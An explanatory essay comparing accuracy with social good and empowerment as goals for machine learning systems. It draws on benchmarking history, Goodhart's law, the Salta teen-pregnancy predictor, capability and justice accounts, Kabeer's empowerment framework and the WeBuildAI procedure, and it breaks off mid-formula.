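# Social good and empowerment as goals for machine learning systems, compared with accuracy targets

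## How accuracy became the usual target, and what it leaves out

Machine learning systems learn patterns from past data and use them to make predictions or produce answers, rather than following rules that someone wrote for each case. Lenders use them to estimate who will repay, hospitals use them to flag patients who may have sepsis, and chat assistants are another example. Developers mostly judge these systems by accuracy, which strictly means the share of cases in which a model's prediction matches the recorded answer. In a looser sense, accuracy covers any narrow score of correctness, such as the share of an assistant's answers that raters approve.

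Accuracy doesn't measure whether a system makes anyone better off, so some researchers have proposed other goals. A system serves social good when it benefits the people it affects as a whole, though accounts differ on what counts as a benefit and how people should share it. A system empowers people when it increases their ability to form and pursue their own goals, including their say over the system itself.

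### Training and testing a model

Suppose a school has 200 new students and 20 places in a tutoring programme. The head teacher wants to give the places to students who might otherwise leave before graduating, and has records on 1,000 former students. Each record is an example that pairs the facts known when the student arrived, such as earlier marks and absences, with a recorded answer, either "graduated" or "left".

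Staff set aside 200 of the records and train a model on the other 800. The model is a formula that uses adjustable numbers to turn the facts about a student into a predicted chance of leaving. Training repeatedly compares the predictions with the recorded answers and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the objective, which is the quantity that training tries to maximize or minimize. One common objective adds up a penalty of −ln(p) for every student, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. For a student who left, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model put the chance of leaving at 0.9, and about 2.3 if it put the chance at 0.1.

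Then comes the test, on the 200 records that played no part in training. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the resulting score as

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, n is the number of test records, xᵢ and yᵢ are the facts and the recorded answer for student i, and ℓ is the penalty when the prediction differs from the answer. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, R̂ is the share of errors and accuracy is 1 − R̂. This accuracy is a fair estimate of how the model will do on new students if the test records are independent of the model, are drawn independently from the same population as the new students, and are numerous enough. With 200 records and a measured accuracy of 85%, the margin of error from chance alone is about five percentage points either way.

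A model can be useless even when its accuracy is high and correctly measured. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that around 90% of Wisconsin students graduate on time. A model that predicted graduation for every student would therefore be right about 90% of the time, but it would not identify anyone to tutor. Developers know this and often prefer scores that reward ranking students in the right order, though those scores still compare predictions with records.

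### Why the field settled on a score

Early researchers in artificial intelligence made large promises that were difficult to check. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build much of an artificial visual system in one summer. After years of disappointment and funding cuts, officials at DARPA, the US defence research agency that had paid for much of this work, needed a way to measure progress. In the late 1980s they adopted the Common Task Framework, under which researchers all work on the same concrete problem with the same public data and are ranked by their performance on unseen data. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the framework to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, and presents it as a response to the charge that glamorous theory had replaced actual performance.

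This arrangement had several advantages. Once someone has recorded the answers, testing another model takes little computing time, whereas finding out whether tutoring keeps students in school takes years. Frequent tests also allowed what *More than Marketing?* (2024) calls hill climbing, in which researchers measure each advance as they make it and then build on it. Clear goals helped newcomers enter the field. The results were also hard to dispute, since people who disagree about what a school is for can still agree on whether a prediction matched the record. That last advantage depends on keeping the test data from the researchers being tested. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) warns that researchers who test their own methods on known data can pick the runs that came out well.

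Shared datasets then spread through the field. Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), describes how David Aha put a collection of them online while he was a graduate student. It also describes how an image classification competition that ran from 2010 to 2017 became the showcase for deep learning, the family of methods behind most current systems. Beating the best previous score became the main way to justify a new method.

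Accuracy is a reasonable standard for some problems. An accurate prediction gives a biologist who wants to know a protein's shape much of what they want, and in 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize for models that far outperformed earlier ones on a protein-structure benchmark. Deciding whom to tutor is different because the prediction is only the first step.

### Prediction, decision, effect and value

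In the school, the model might predict a 70% chance that a certain student will leave, but staff must still decide what to do about it. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) notes that school leaders may struggle to match help to a model's output, for example when deciding whether a predicted risk of 51% or 90% should trigger it. Staff may also disregard the output. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a large pilot study of software that recommended programmes for jobseekers, in which caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

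The effect of tutoring is the difference between a student's chance of leaving with it and without it. A student with a 70% chance of leaving, whose family is about to lose its home, may stay at 70% even with the best tutor available. Another at 40%, who is stuck on algebra, might drop to 20% with tutoring. Even if the model predicts both risks exactly, choosing the student with the higher risk would give the place to the one tutoring cannot help. The value of tutoring is what the change in risk is worth to the student and the family, who may also count lost wages from an afternoon job, or mind being on the list at all.

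Wisconsin has run a system similar to this example since 2012. Its Dropout Early Warning System estimates how likely public school students in grades 5 to 8 are to graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that the predictions sorted students well, with nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduating on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk. But the state only recommended, and did not require, that schools attend to high-risk students first, and the researchers suspect that schools lacked the guidance and resources to use the scores to help students.

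To estimate the effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared students on either side of the score at which the risk label changes, who are otherwise much alike. The higher-risk label may have raised the likelihood of on-time graduation by 5% (95% confidence interval −2% to 12%), but it may also have had no effect. This estimate applies mainly to students near the cut-off. They argue that a simpler rule, using only facts about schools and districts, would have targeted help just as effectively, even though adding individual data makes the predictions slightly more accurate.

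The graduation rate does not measure how students react to being labeled high risk. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who had attended Milwaukee's schools, objected that listing children as high risk meant "you're already labeling them" and not giving them a chance. A few interviews cannot establish how common that reaction is, but tests on old records would not detect this drawback at all.

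Prediction can be part of an effective programme. Liu and colleagues also report a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial tested advising and data together, so the gain cannot be attributed to either alone.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The recorded answer in the school's data is itself a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. The head teacher cares about students who need help and could use it, but the records show which students left. Almost every objective in machine learning is a proxy, because training needs numbers and most purposes are not numerical.

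The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised his observation to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this principle to machine learning. A benchmark score tracks ability only while nobody is optimising for it. Once developers train on public data that contains the test questions, report results selectively, or tune a model to its raters' tastes, the score increasingly reflects those efforts.

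This can happen without cheating. Suppose the school tries many tutoring methods and keeps the one with the highest end-of-term test scores. The proxy is M = G + ξ, where M is the test score, G is what students learned, and ξ is everything else that affects the score, such as drilling on last year's questions. A method with a very high M is probably high in both G and ξ. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves with equal spread, a method that scores two units above average has, on average, one unit of extra learning and one unit from other factors. The school gets half the learning gain it expects, which is still worth having.

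Suppose ξ, the gap between score and learning, has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. A tutor who has seen the exam paper would produce such a value. If the school compares only a handful of teaching methods, it may never encounter a case like this. If it compares thousands, the top score will almost certainly come from one, and the learning behind it will be roughly average, so the wider search leaves the school with a worse method.

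*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports, however, that optimising the proxy remains useful even under strong pressure when the true goal has the heavier tail, a case known as benign Goodhart. Some earlier analyses had assumed that the goal and the discrepancy were independent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption and found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. They also give an example of over-optimisation with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy. Whether it is safe to optimise a proxy hard therefore depends on how its errors behave at the extremes, where the school has the least data.

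### What machine learning papers have valued

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known measure of how much attention researchers paid to these concerns while scores were rising. It covers the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. They also graded each paper on how it justified its project and whether it discussed possible harm.

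Performance came up as a value in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

| How the paper treated societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not mention it | 68% |
| Mentioned it without justifying the connection | 17% |
| Justified the connection somewhat | 11% |
| Justified the connection rigorously | 4% |

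Fewer papers addressed potential harms. One discussed them, one mentioned them, and the other 98 made no reference to them. Birhane and colleagues also noticed that authors used words like "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for accuracy and averaged correctness over all cases with equal weight, which is itself a choice about whose errors matter.

These figures depend on coders' judgement. After correcting for chance, two coders labelling the same paper agreed only moderately on its values, though they agreed better on the grades for societal need and harm. The sample consists of the papers that other researchers cited most, so it shows what the field rewarded more than what typical work was like. It also predates changes at NeurIPS, which began to require a broader impact statement with every paper in 2020 and, as *AI Ethics Statements* records, replaced it with a checklist in 2021.

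Authors write more about harms when a conference tells them to. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), a study of research on attacks that fool models, found that 45 of 88 papers discussed negative societal impacts, although people who study attacks have more reason than most to think about misuse. But authors can meet the requirements by writing very little. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reprints a NeurIPS checklist on which authors may answer "N/A" to the question about positive and negative impacts if they explain why. According to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), ICML went further and supplied ready-made wording for authors who felt they had little to say.

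Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the public checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a large language-processing conference. They found that 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks, and that authors answered questions about reproducibility far more fully than questions about ethics. Leaving risks out of a paper does not prove carelessness, since some papers carry few. But among main-track authors who answered "no" to the risk question, 17.1% left the explanation blank.

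Broader counts of papers show less change than the new rules might suggest. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, 2025) used software to classify about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. They judged that 12% had a main research question about society, with no clear trend over time. The share was 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars but no one from the natural sciences or medicine, and 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers. Jiang, August and colleagues (*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, 2025) found that abstracts in computer vision and similar fields still stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Neither study repeats Birhane and colleagues' method, so the percentages are not comparable.

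Many researchers would defend this division of labour on the grounds that a better learning method can serve good or bad purposes, its inventors cannot foresee them all, and the people who deploy it are better placed to check the results. This argument has some merit for a theorem about learning, but it is less convincing when a paper advertises a benefit. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) point out in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that even papers in the application tracks of major conferences tend to rely exclusively on benchmark results, which cannot show that a promised benefit occurred. They name one long-running conference on deployed applications as an exception.

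Measuring benefit would still leave out empowerment, because a system can benefit people while taking away their choices. In the settings that Liu and colleagues describe, officials can choose how to act on a prediction, while the people it concerns can only respond, appeal or contest. If the school makes tutoring compulsory for its 20 highest-risk students, more of them may graduate, but they will all lose some free afternoons and have no say in whether they attend. If it lets families sign up instead, they keep the choice, but the places may go to families who read the school's emails, and fewer students may graduate as a result.

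## What counts as social good

A forecast of graduation rates can help a head teacher choose between compulsory and voluntary tutoring. But someone must also decide how much a graduation is worth compared with a term of afternoons lost to tutoring, and how much a family's refusal should count. Anyone who builds a system for social good makes similar decisions, though few explain them. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet, in *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, cite a count of 214 initiatives on responsible or socially beneficial AI, but found that very few papers define "social good" concisely. Some definitions they found were as broad as "human well-being on a large scale".

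### Green's critique

In *Data Science as Political Action* (2018), Ben Green argues that data scientists recognise social good by intuition. They assume that crime and poverty are bad, and that a project against either must be good. As a result, politically opposed projects are all called social good. Some researchers use data to hold police officers accountable or to find alternatives to prison, while others predict and classify crimes to help the police investigate.

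Green's main example is a project at the University of Southern California's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society. The centre introduced the project by discussing extremist organisations such as ISIS, but its only publication was about classifying gang crimes in Los Angeles, using police gang data that Green calls notoriously biased. When critics warned of harm to minority communities, a senior author replied, "It's basic research." A police commander might see a better classifier as a public service, but residents whom officers wrongly take for gang members would see it as a harm.

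Green complains that researchers are praised for doing good without having to defend their view of what is good, and that the judgements of people already in power then pass as neutral facts. He does not want everyone to adopt one definition. A doctor and a patient usually want the same result, but the police and the people they watch may not. This weakens the possible reply that researchers can do good without defining it, just as doctors treat patients without a definition of health.

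### A pregnancy predictor in Salta

Salta is a largely rural province in northern Argentina where almost half the population lives in poverty. Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda (2023), in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos*, report that more than 18% of births there in 2017 were to mothers under 19. That year the provincial government agreed with Microsoft to build two systems, one to predict which children would drop out of school and one to predict which girls would become pregnant.

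The data came from interviews in low-income districts of the provincial capital in 2016 and 2017. According to Pedace and colleagues, the survey covered just under 300,000 people, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. The interviewers obtained consent for minors from the head of the household. *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) lists the recorded facts, including age, ethnicity, disability, neighbourhood, whether the bathroom had hot water, and whether the girl was or had ever been pregnant. The officials did not collect this information from boys, and they appear to have asked nothing about contraception, sex education or sexual violence.

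A model calculated each girl's probability of pregnancy from these records, and the list of names went to the province's Ministry of Early Childhood. The ministry never specified what it would do with the list. Pedace and colleagues describe an interview in which the official in charge spoke of "family strengthening". When asked whether the programme included sex education and condoms, he said only that his office passed the results to the relevant departments.

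The system became famous in April 2018, when the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that technology could identify girls by name and address, years ahead, who were "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. Hernández Jurado and Maitra (2025), in *The ‘AI for Good’ Agenda*, give 86% as the system's accuracy, but the governor was describing an individual girl's chance of pregnancy. A model can give some girls a score of 86% and still be wrong about most of the others. The ministry's technology coordinator claimed a higher accuracy, almost 90% in a pilot, and WIRED's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022) quotes the developers' claim of 98.2%.

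These figures are unreliable, and the true accuracy is unknown. Journalists linked the governor's claim to a method that a Microsoft Argentina employee had described online. LIAA, an artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, examined the method. In *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), LIAA explains that the developer added near-copies of the records of girls who had been pregnant, to balance the two groups, before splitting the data into training and test sets. One girl's record could therefore be in the training set and its near-copy in the test set, where a model that had only memorised the details would predict correctly.

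Better testing would not have fixed the forecast, because the survey recorded each girl's circumstances on the day of the interview. At best, the model could identify girls who were or had been pregnant. Predicting pregnancies five or six years ahead would have required data from five or six years before each one. LIAA also doubted the survey answers, since families often hide teenage pregnancies, and some groups may do so more than others.

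Even the reported error rate implies many mistakes. Eticas Foundation's *Microsoft partners with Argentinian Province to predict teenage pregnancies and school drop-outs* gives a false-positive rate of 15%. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 girls would become pregnant. If the model caught all 100, it would also flag 15% of the other 900, or 135 girls, so most of the girls it flagged would not become pregnant.

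Even if the system in Salta had worked, it would still have needed a purpose that people could defend. There are at least five accounts of what makes such a purpose good, and they differ on what was wrong there.

### Good causes

On the simplest account, a project is good if it addresses a recognised problem such as disease or hunger. Many funders and researchers take their list of problems from the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that UN member states adopted in 2015. This approach is practical because governments with very different politics agreed to the goals, so a team working on malaria does not have to settle moral questions first. The Salta system counts as good by this test, since teenage pregnancy bears on the goals for health, education and gender equality.

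But any response to a listed problem counts equally under the test, even if it has no effect. Hardcastle, Raman and colleagues (2024) object in *Rethinking AI for Good* that people who treat "the good" as built into the goals can overlook how others pursue them and how this affects the intended beneficiaries. One goal concerns peace and justice, and developers could claim to serve it with either a police accountability tool or a gang classifier.

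Defenders of the label have responded by adding conditions. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed seven in 2020. Developers should:

- state claims that tests could prove false, and deploy the system in small steps;
- guard against people manipulating the inputs;
- intervene in ways that suit the people receiving the help;
- explain the system, and its purpose, in terms those people can use;
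- protect privacy and obtain consent;
- remove irrelevant data that could make decisions unfair;
- leave people free to decide for themselves what things mean.

These conditions would have caught much of what went wrong in Salta, where the ministry published no outcomes, used ethnicity as an input and did not rely on the girls' own consent. But they only partly address Green's argument, because they mostly concern how to run a project. Residents could still object to the purpose of a gang classifier even if the team tested it in stages, cleaned its data and explained it clearly.

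### Welfare

A welfarist judges a project by its results, whatever its topic. On this account, a system is good to the extent that the people it affects are better off, in total, than they would be without it. Many welfarists give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose a city can fund one of two services. The first gives 100 comfortable households 2 units of welfare each, and the second gives 30 poor households 5 units each. The first produces the larger total, 200 units to 150. If gains to poor households count one and a half times as much, the second scores higher, 225 to 200.

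This account is attractive because it gives no credit for good intentions and weighs all the harms against the benefits. In Salta, the harms included the intrusion of the survey and the risk of stigma for girls on the list. The benefits depended entirely on what officials did next, and WIRED found no official data on outcomes. If nothing useful followed, the project did more harm than good, however accurate the model was. The harm from false positives also depends on how the list is used. Even a poor list might have done more good than harm if nurses had used it to offer contraception discreetly, because a girl flagged by mistake would lose little by declining.

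The standard objection to adding up welfare is that small gains to many people can justify serious harm to a few. If enough taxpayers each saved a little, their savings could outweigh the humiliation of several hundred girls. Giving extra weight to the worst-off makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Welfarists reply that any government with a limited budget trades some people's interests against others', and that making the weights explicit at least lets critics dispute them. Welfarists can also treat certain rights as limits that no total may override, but then they need a separate argument for those rights.

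It is also hard to say how well someone is faring. The obvious method is to ask, and the answers can mislead.

### Capabilities

In a 1944 survey near Calcutta, almost half of the widowers called their health poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were generally the more deprived group. The economist Amartya Sen used this result to illustrate what philosophers call adaptive preferences. People who have long gone without something often stop wanting it, or stop seeing its absence as a problem. A system designed to satisfy people could therefore score well by serving those who have learned to expect little.

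Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum propose comparing people's capabilities instead, meaning what each person is actually able to do or be. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but the person fasting has the option to eat. Equal incomes can also leave people with different capabilities, since a wheelchair user may need more money than a neighbour to get to the same job.

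For a 15-year-old in Salta, the relevant capability is deciding whether and when to have a child. That takes information, contraception, protection from sexual violence, and legal options if she becomes pregnant. Hagerty and colleagues report that until 2018 the province did not provide comprehensive sex education, although national law had required it since 2007. On this account, a fall in teenage births would not by itself show that the system did good, because births might also have fallen if frightened parents had kept their daughters at home, leaving the girls less free.

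Critics worry that the idea of adaptive preferences lets outsiders overrule people. Some girls want to be mothers at 17, and it seems insulting to tell them that poverty has distorted their wishes. The usual reply is that the approach protects people's options without choosing for them, so a girl who has real alternatives and still wants a child can have one. This is a good answer for adults but a less complete one for a 12-year-old, because almost everyone accepts some limits on what children may choose.

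Sen and Nussbaum disagree about who should decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum defends a list of ten, including bodily health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment, and argues that every government owes its citizens a minimum level of each. She contends that without a list, a government can ignore whatever it finds inconvenient. Sen refuses to fix a list because he thinks the selection should depend on the purpose at hand and on public discussion. The dispute has practical consequences in Salta, where the governor opposed legalising abortion. Nussbaum counts reproductive choice as part of bodily integrity, and the governor would probably have rejected that entry if it covered abortion.

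Alex John London and Hoda Heidari have applied the capability approach to AI. They hold that a system benefits people in a meaningful way when it helps them advance their own life plans while respecting their basic entitlements. They also describe how apparent help can go wrong through unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation or domination. Their account provides the stated view of the good that Green demands and is more specific than a list of worthy topics, but developers who used it would still have to decide which capabilities to count.

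### Justice and power

Under all three accounts, a system can count as socially good if it improves matters slightly but leaves an unfair institution unchanged. People who define social good as changing unfair structures see this as a serious defect. Green gives the example of wage theft, in which employers withhold pay they legally owe. He writes that it costs its victims more than all other kinds of theft combined, but police rarely enforce the law against it, so discussions of predictive policing leave it out. Predictive policing software with no statistical errors would still direct officers towards the crimes of the poor.

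Green's other main case is pretrial detention in the United States, where courts may jail defendants who cannot afford bail. Many reformers accept detention but want to choose the detainees better, by replacing bail with a model that predicts who will miss a court date or be rearrested. Others want to end both bail and pretrial detention. Green thinks data scientists almost always side with the first group because their methods start from an existing system and its goals. He compares this approach to a search procedure that always takes the best next step and so stops at the top of the nearest hill, even if there are higher ones.

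One objection is that people in jail now cannot wait for a better society, and a model that frees some of them does immediate good. Green accepts small steps, but he wants reformers to judge them by the longer-term changes they lead to, and he warns that officials can take credit for a new algorithm while blocking larger changes. He also cites a survey in which 46% of American voters supported ending cash bail and 24% opposed it, which suggests that this larger change is not utopian. However, the survey does not show that risk models make the change less likely, and the argument against the models depends heavily on that claim. If a model frees people without delaying larger changes, Green's account gives little reason to reject it.

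A critic concerned with power would point out that the province of Salta collected intimate data on poor girls, many of them from Indigenous or migrant families, and none on the boys and men involved. Hagerty and colleagues place the system in the tradition of *puericultura*, an early twentieth-century branch of eugenics in which Argentine officials monitored mothers to improve the population. One partner organisation was the CONIN foundation, whose founder, Abel Albino, campaigned against abortion and contraception and described Argentina as "dangerously empty". The historical parallel is suggestive, but Hagerty and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far Albino was personally involved. Even without the parallel, the one-sided data collection is enough to support the charge of unfairness.

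### Fair process

Philosophers still disagree about welfare, capability and justice, but governments have to act anyway, so some people define good by procedure. They consider a system good if the people it affects would endorse it after a fair process, in which those people had the relevant facts and an equal chance to object. Such a process also gives developers knowledge they lack. A girl in Salta, for example, could have told them that condoms were hard to get, or that a visit from the ministry would start rumours.

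The province did little to meet this standard. Microsoft said in its announcements that people gave their information voluntarily, but WIRED quotes Ana Pérez Declercq, who directed an observatory of violence against women, on how difficult it would have been to refuse. Families depended on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk. The World Wide Web Foundation, a group that campaigned for an open internet, asked the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's impact and explain the theory behind it, but the ministry did none of these things.

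A fair process could have approved the system, though. Urtubey was an elected governor, and about 91% of the province's people are Catholic, so a well-informed majority might have backed a programme run with Catholic charities. Proceduralists answer that a majority vote is unfair to a minority who bear all the burdens, and that the girls should have had a say as individuals. That answer is persuasive, but it relies on a view about what people owe one another, which the procedure was meant to avoid relying on. It also leaves open how much say to give a ten-year-old, and whether her parents may speak for her.

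Hardcastle and colleagues would first learn how a problem affects people and what those people already do about it, and only then ask whether AI could help. In Salta, this approach might have led to a clinic or a school course instead of a model.

### How people use the label now

The main international use of the label is AI for Good, a programme that the UN's telecommunications agency has run since 2017. It holds a regular summit and supports start-ups through an "Innovation Factory", which looks for practical uses of AI that can grow worldwide and advance the Sustainable Development Goals. In the terms used above, the programme defines good mainly by cause. Hernández Jurado and Maitra object to the emphasis on growth because a product that must work everywhere unchanged is unlikely to fit any one place well. They would prefer the programme to fund local groups that define the problem themselves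 and consider low-tech answers first.

Abeba Birhane, who led the study of values in machine learning papers, would drop the term. In an interview that the AI Now Institute published ahead of the 2026 AI Impact Summit in India, she argued that ending hunger or gender violence requires political will and negotiation, which technology can't provide. She also said the label helps companies deflect criticism, and that Microsoft and Google advertise their good works while contributing to war, inequality and environmental damage. She asked governments to demand evidence of benefits before adopting AI, and to support small community projects that make no grand claims.

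Birhane is right that AI cannot end hunger by itself, but a tool can help with part of a problem without resolving its politics. *How Good Is NLP?* (Jin, Chauhan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a public collection of COVID-19 papers, built so that software could help health experts find what they needed. Birhane's demand for evidence is harder to answer. It also applies to the small community projects, which can fail their users just as corporate ones can. She praised several of them from personal knowledge, without giving results.

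### What a measurement could settle

Suppose Salta had run a randomized trial in which officials visited half of the girls on the list, and over five years 10% of those girls had a child, compared with 20% of the others. A health economist might call this a success. A feminist campaigner would ask whether the visitors had offered contraception or threatened to withhold milk. Albino, who thought the country needed more people, might regret that there were fewer births, and one of the girls might say that the visits had shamed her in front of her neighbours.

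These people would accept the same numbers, but some of their disagreement is still factual, and further measurement could settle it. Researchers could find out what the visitors said, whether girls gained access to contraception and how many felt ashamed. Such evidence often narrows a disagreement that seemed to be about values. For instance, two people who disagree about risk models in court may both want fewer people in jail but differ in what they predict judges will do with the scores.

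The rest of the disagreement is about what to count as a benefit, how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and who has the authority to decide. Jin and colleagues offer a formula that shows how these judgements enter a calculation. They estimate the impact of a piece of research, t, from the applications, x, that it may lead to:

I(t) = Σ p(x) × c(x) × I(x)

Here p(x) is the chance that developers succeed in building the application, c(x) is the research's contribution to it, and I(x) is the application's own impact. Suppose that better speech recognition for a minority language could lead to a medical helpline, with a probability of 0.5 and an impact of +100, and to phone surveillance, with a probability of 0.3 and an impact of −200. If the research contributes 0.2 to each, the total is 10 − 12 = −2. Someone who thinks the surveillance is half as bad gets 10 − 6 = +4. Better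 data could improve the probability estimates and show how many calls the police intercepted, but it could not show how many intercepted calls are as bad as one missed diagnosis.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their terms cannot be calculated directly. To help researchers act despite moral disagreement, they suggest judging a project separately by its consequences, the duties it respects or breaks, and the character it expresses, then preferring projects that do reasonably well on all three and rejecting any that is completely unacceptable on one. This works for clear cases. It would probably have ruled out the Salta system, which had no demonstrated benefit and made consent a formality. It works less well for the gang classifier, because people disagree about whether that project is unacceptable.

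Asking people for their values does not settle what counts as social good. In a survey of professional philosophers that Jin and colleagues cite, 25.9% favoured theories based on duties, 23.6% on consequences and 18.2% on virtue. Even if most had agreed, others could still have thought them wrong. Polling the public also requires deciding whom to include. In Salta, adults and teenage girls might have given different answers.

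The choice of what to measure also limits the possible results. Officials in Salta recorded whether a girl's bathroom had hot water but not whether she could get contraception, so their data could link pregnancy to poverty but not to a lack of choice. The girls appear to have had no part in choosing the questions.

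## What it means to empower the people a system affects

Empowerment could have meant two things for a girl in Salta, and a system can provide either one without the other. A nurse working from the ministry's list could have brought her contraception, which would have helped her decide for herself whether to have a child. The ministry could also have let girls like her help choose the survey's questions or decide whether to make a list.

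### Resources, agency and achievements

Much of the research on empowerment builds on the work of the economist Naila Kabeer. *Resources, Agency, Achievements* (Kabeer, 1999) describes women's empowerment as the process by which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices gain it. Strategic choices, such as where to live, what work to do and whether to marry, shape the rest of a person's life. Because the definition requires people to gain this ability, a new trading app does not empower a rich investor who already had it.

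Kabeer divides the ability to choose into resources, agency and achievements. Resources are the money, skills and helpful relatives a woman can draw on, along with future claims such as an inheritance. Agency is her ability to set goals and act on them. IFPRI's *WEAI Glossary* (2025), written for an index of women's empowerment in agriculture, counts negotiation and even deception as agency, so a farmer who hides some of her earnings from a controlling husband is exercising agency. Achievements are the results, such as better health. These categories can overlap. Glennerster's *Alternative frameworks* lists contraception as an achievement, but for a girl in Salta it would also be a resource for making other choices.

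Empowerment can't be judged by achievements alone, because a person's health can improve through decisions that someone else made for her. In a talk reported by BroadAgenda, Kabeer said that higher living standards and greater wellbeing are good but do not necessarily challenge power, and that having a job is not the same as being empowered. Kabeer's view separates empowerment from welfare. It is closer to the capability approach, which also looks at what people are able to do, but Kabeer pays more attention to how they became able to do it.

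### Power over, power to, and feeling in control

Kabeer (2005), in *Gender equality and women's empowerment*, treats power as the ability to make choices. The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguishes "power to", the ability to bring something about, from "power over", the ability to make other people comply. A budgeting app may give a borrower more power to plan her spending without changing her lender's power over her.

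According to Lukes, power over others does not always involve an open dispute. A lender can win an argument with an applicant, but it can also keep a question off the agenda, for example by never letting customers discuss whether phone records should affect their credit. In the least visible case, people come to want what suits the powerful, which is one way adaptive preferences can form. An applicant who believes people like her don't deserve credit will not complain about a refusal.

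Empowerment also includes what psychologists call self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do what she sets out to do. This belief affects what people do, since someone who expects a refusal may never apply. But self-efficacy can rise even when a person's actual control has not changed.

Suppose Maria, who cleans offices, wants to borrow $6,000 for a van so she can start her own cleaning business. Her bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 90%, and its model puts hers at 86%. The bank is considering three changes.

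| Change | Maria's resources | Her agency | Her sense of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to her, but track her phone and freeze her card if her spending looks risky | Rise | Rises when she buys the van, then falls | Could go either way |
| Refuse, but tell her that repaying a $400 card debt would qualify her | Unchanged for now | Rises | Probably rises |
| Refuse, but add a chat window for her story, which nobody reads | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises until she finds out |

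The tracked loan is the hardest to judge. Maria can turn it down, so the offer gives her an extra option. But once she accepts, the bank has power over her daily spending, and if every lender imposes the same terms, turning it down means going without a van. A more accurate model would not necessarily help her either. It might put her chance of repaying at 93% or at 80%, and at 80% she would be less likely to get a loan than before.

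### Who gets the power

All three changes concern Maria's control over her own life. Having a say over the system would be a different kind of power. She might help decide whether the bank may use phone records, or how much risk it should accept. People often have one kind of power without the other. Drivers get around more easily with a navigation app whose design they cannot influence. Maria could join a customer panel, persuade the bank to stop using phone records and still not get her loan.

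It also matters whose power a system increases. The loan officer is the user, Maria is the person the bank decides about, and her brother may be a bystander. If the bank copies her contacts and calls him when she misses a payment, the system affects him even though he never applied for a loan. When a company says its software empowers people, it often means the users. A detailed risk profile helps the loan officer sort applicants, which gives the officer more power over Maria. Pratyusha Kalluri, who has studied the values in machine learning papers, has urged developers to empower the people in the data instead, for example with tools for auditing a decision or demanding recourse. Bystanders are harder to help because they may not know the system exists.

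Maria cannot have complete control over the bank's decision, because a bank that let applicants approve their own loans would soon lose its depositors' money. People who have a say over a system usually share the decision with others, and somebody has to combine their different views.

### WeBuildAI

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations that feed people. For each donation, a dispatcher had to choose among hundreds of recipients, and dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had served recently. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations, though nobody had planned this. Staff were also unsure how to balance short journeys against greater need. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to build a matching algorithm, using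 a procedure they called WeBuildAI.

Participants began by comparing cases in pairs. Each person answered 40 to 50 questions that described two possible recipients by factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation, and chose which should get the food. The researchers then fitted a separate model to each person's answers. In this model, the value that person i places on giving the food to recipient x is

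μᵢ(x) = βᵢᵀx

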